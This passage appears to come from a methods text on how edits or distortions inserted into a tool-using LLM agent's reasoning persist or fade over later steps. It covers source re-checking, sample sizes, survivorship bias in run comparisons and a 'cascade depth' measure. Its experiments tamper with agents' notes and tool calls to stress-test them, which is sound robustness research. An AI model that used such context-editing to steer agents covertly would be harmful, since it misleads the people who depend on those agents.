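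Returning to the original source should help a change fade. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) presents a formal model in which a distortion's influence declines with each step and disappears after *m* steps if the agent checks its sources every *m* steps. The decline is an assumption of the model, not a finding. Checking sources works only while they are intact. The coding agent may stop blaming the time-zone table if it rereads the error trace, but if it has already rewritten the table, rereading that file will show only its own changes.

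An edit's effect is most likely to grow when the agent builds on the changed result without checking it, loses the evidence behind it, or makes changes that later steps depend on. A coding agent should therefore recover from an edit more easily than an agent doing a long web search.

### Why a late effect is hard to trace to the edit

Detecting a small gap takes many runs. In the illustration with *r* at 0.2, about a dozen runs per arm would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap right after the edit. Ten steps later, it would take about 3,200 runs per arm to detect the difference between 22% and 19%. If *r* is 0, about 40 per arm would be enough. An experiment of ordinary size can therefore find late effects that barely fade, but it can't distinguish a small remaining effect from none.

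Suppose the agent's reasoning is edited at turn 5. With enough runs, an average difference between edited and placebo runs at turn 30 is due to the edit, but it combines the edit's direct effect with its indirect effects through the turns in between. In a single run, the agent's random choices since turn 5 could have produced the same outcome without the edit.

Runs also end at different times. In the grid experiment, 60% of continuations with the truthful note used all 24 steps, compared with 80% of those with the rewritten call. A comparison of only the runs still active at step 24 would therefore use a different selection from each group. If edited agents that recover tend to finish early, the runs still active will make the edit look more harmful than it was. Experimenters should keep finished runs in the comparison by carrying their final state forward.

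Measuring the same runs at several fixed steps, instead of only at the end, helps show whether a change grows or fades. *AgentDiff* (2026) uses a simple measure called "cascade depth" to study changes in the wording of a task. Cascade depth is the number of consecutive steps after the first difference that match nothing later in the original run. The coding agent's brief detour to the time-zone table would have a depth of 1, and a run that never returned would have a depth equal to its number of remaining steps. As with other measures of action sequences, the experimenter also needs the placebo value for comparison and a record of changed files.
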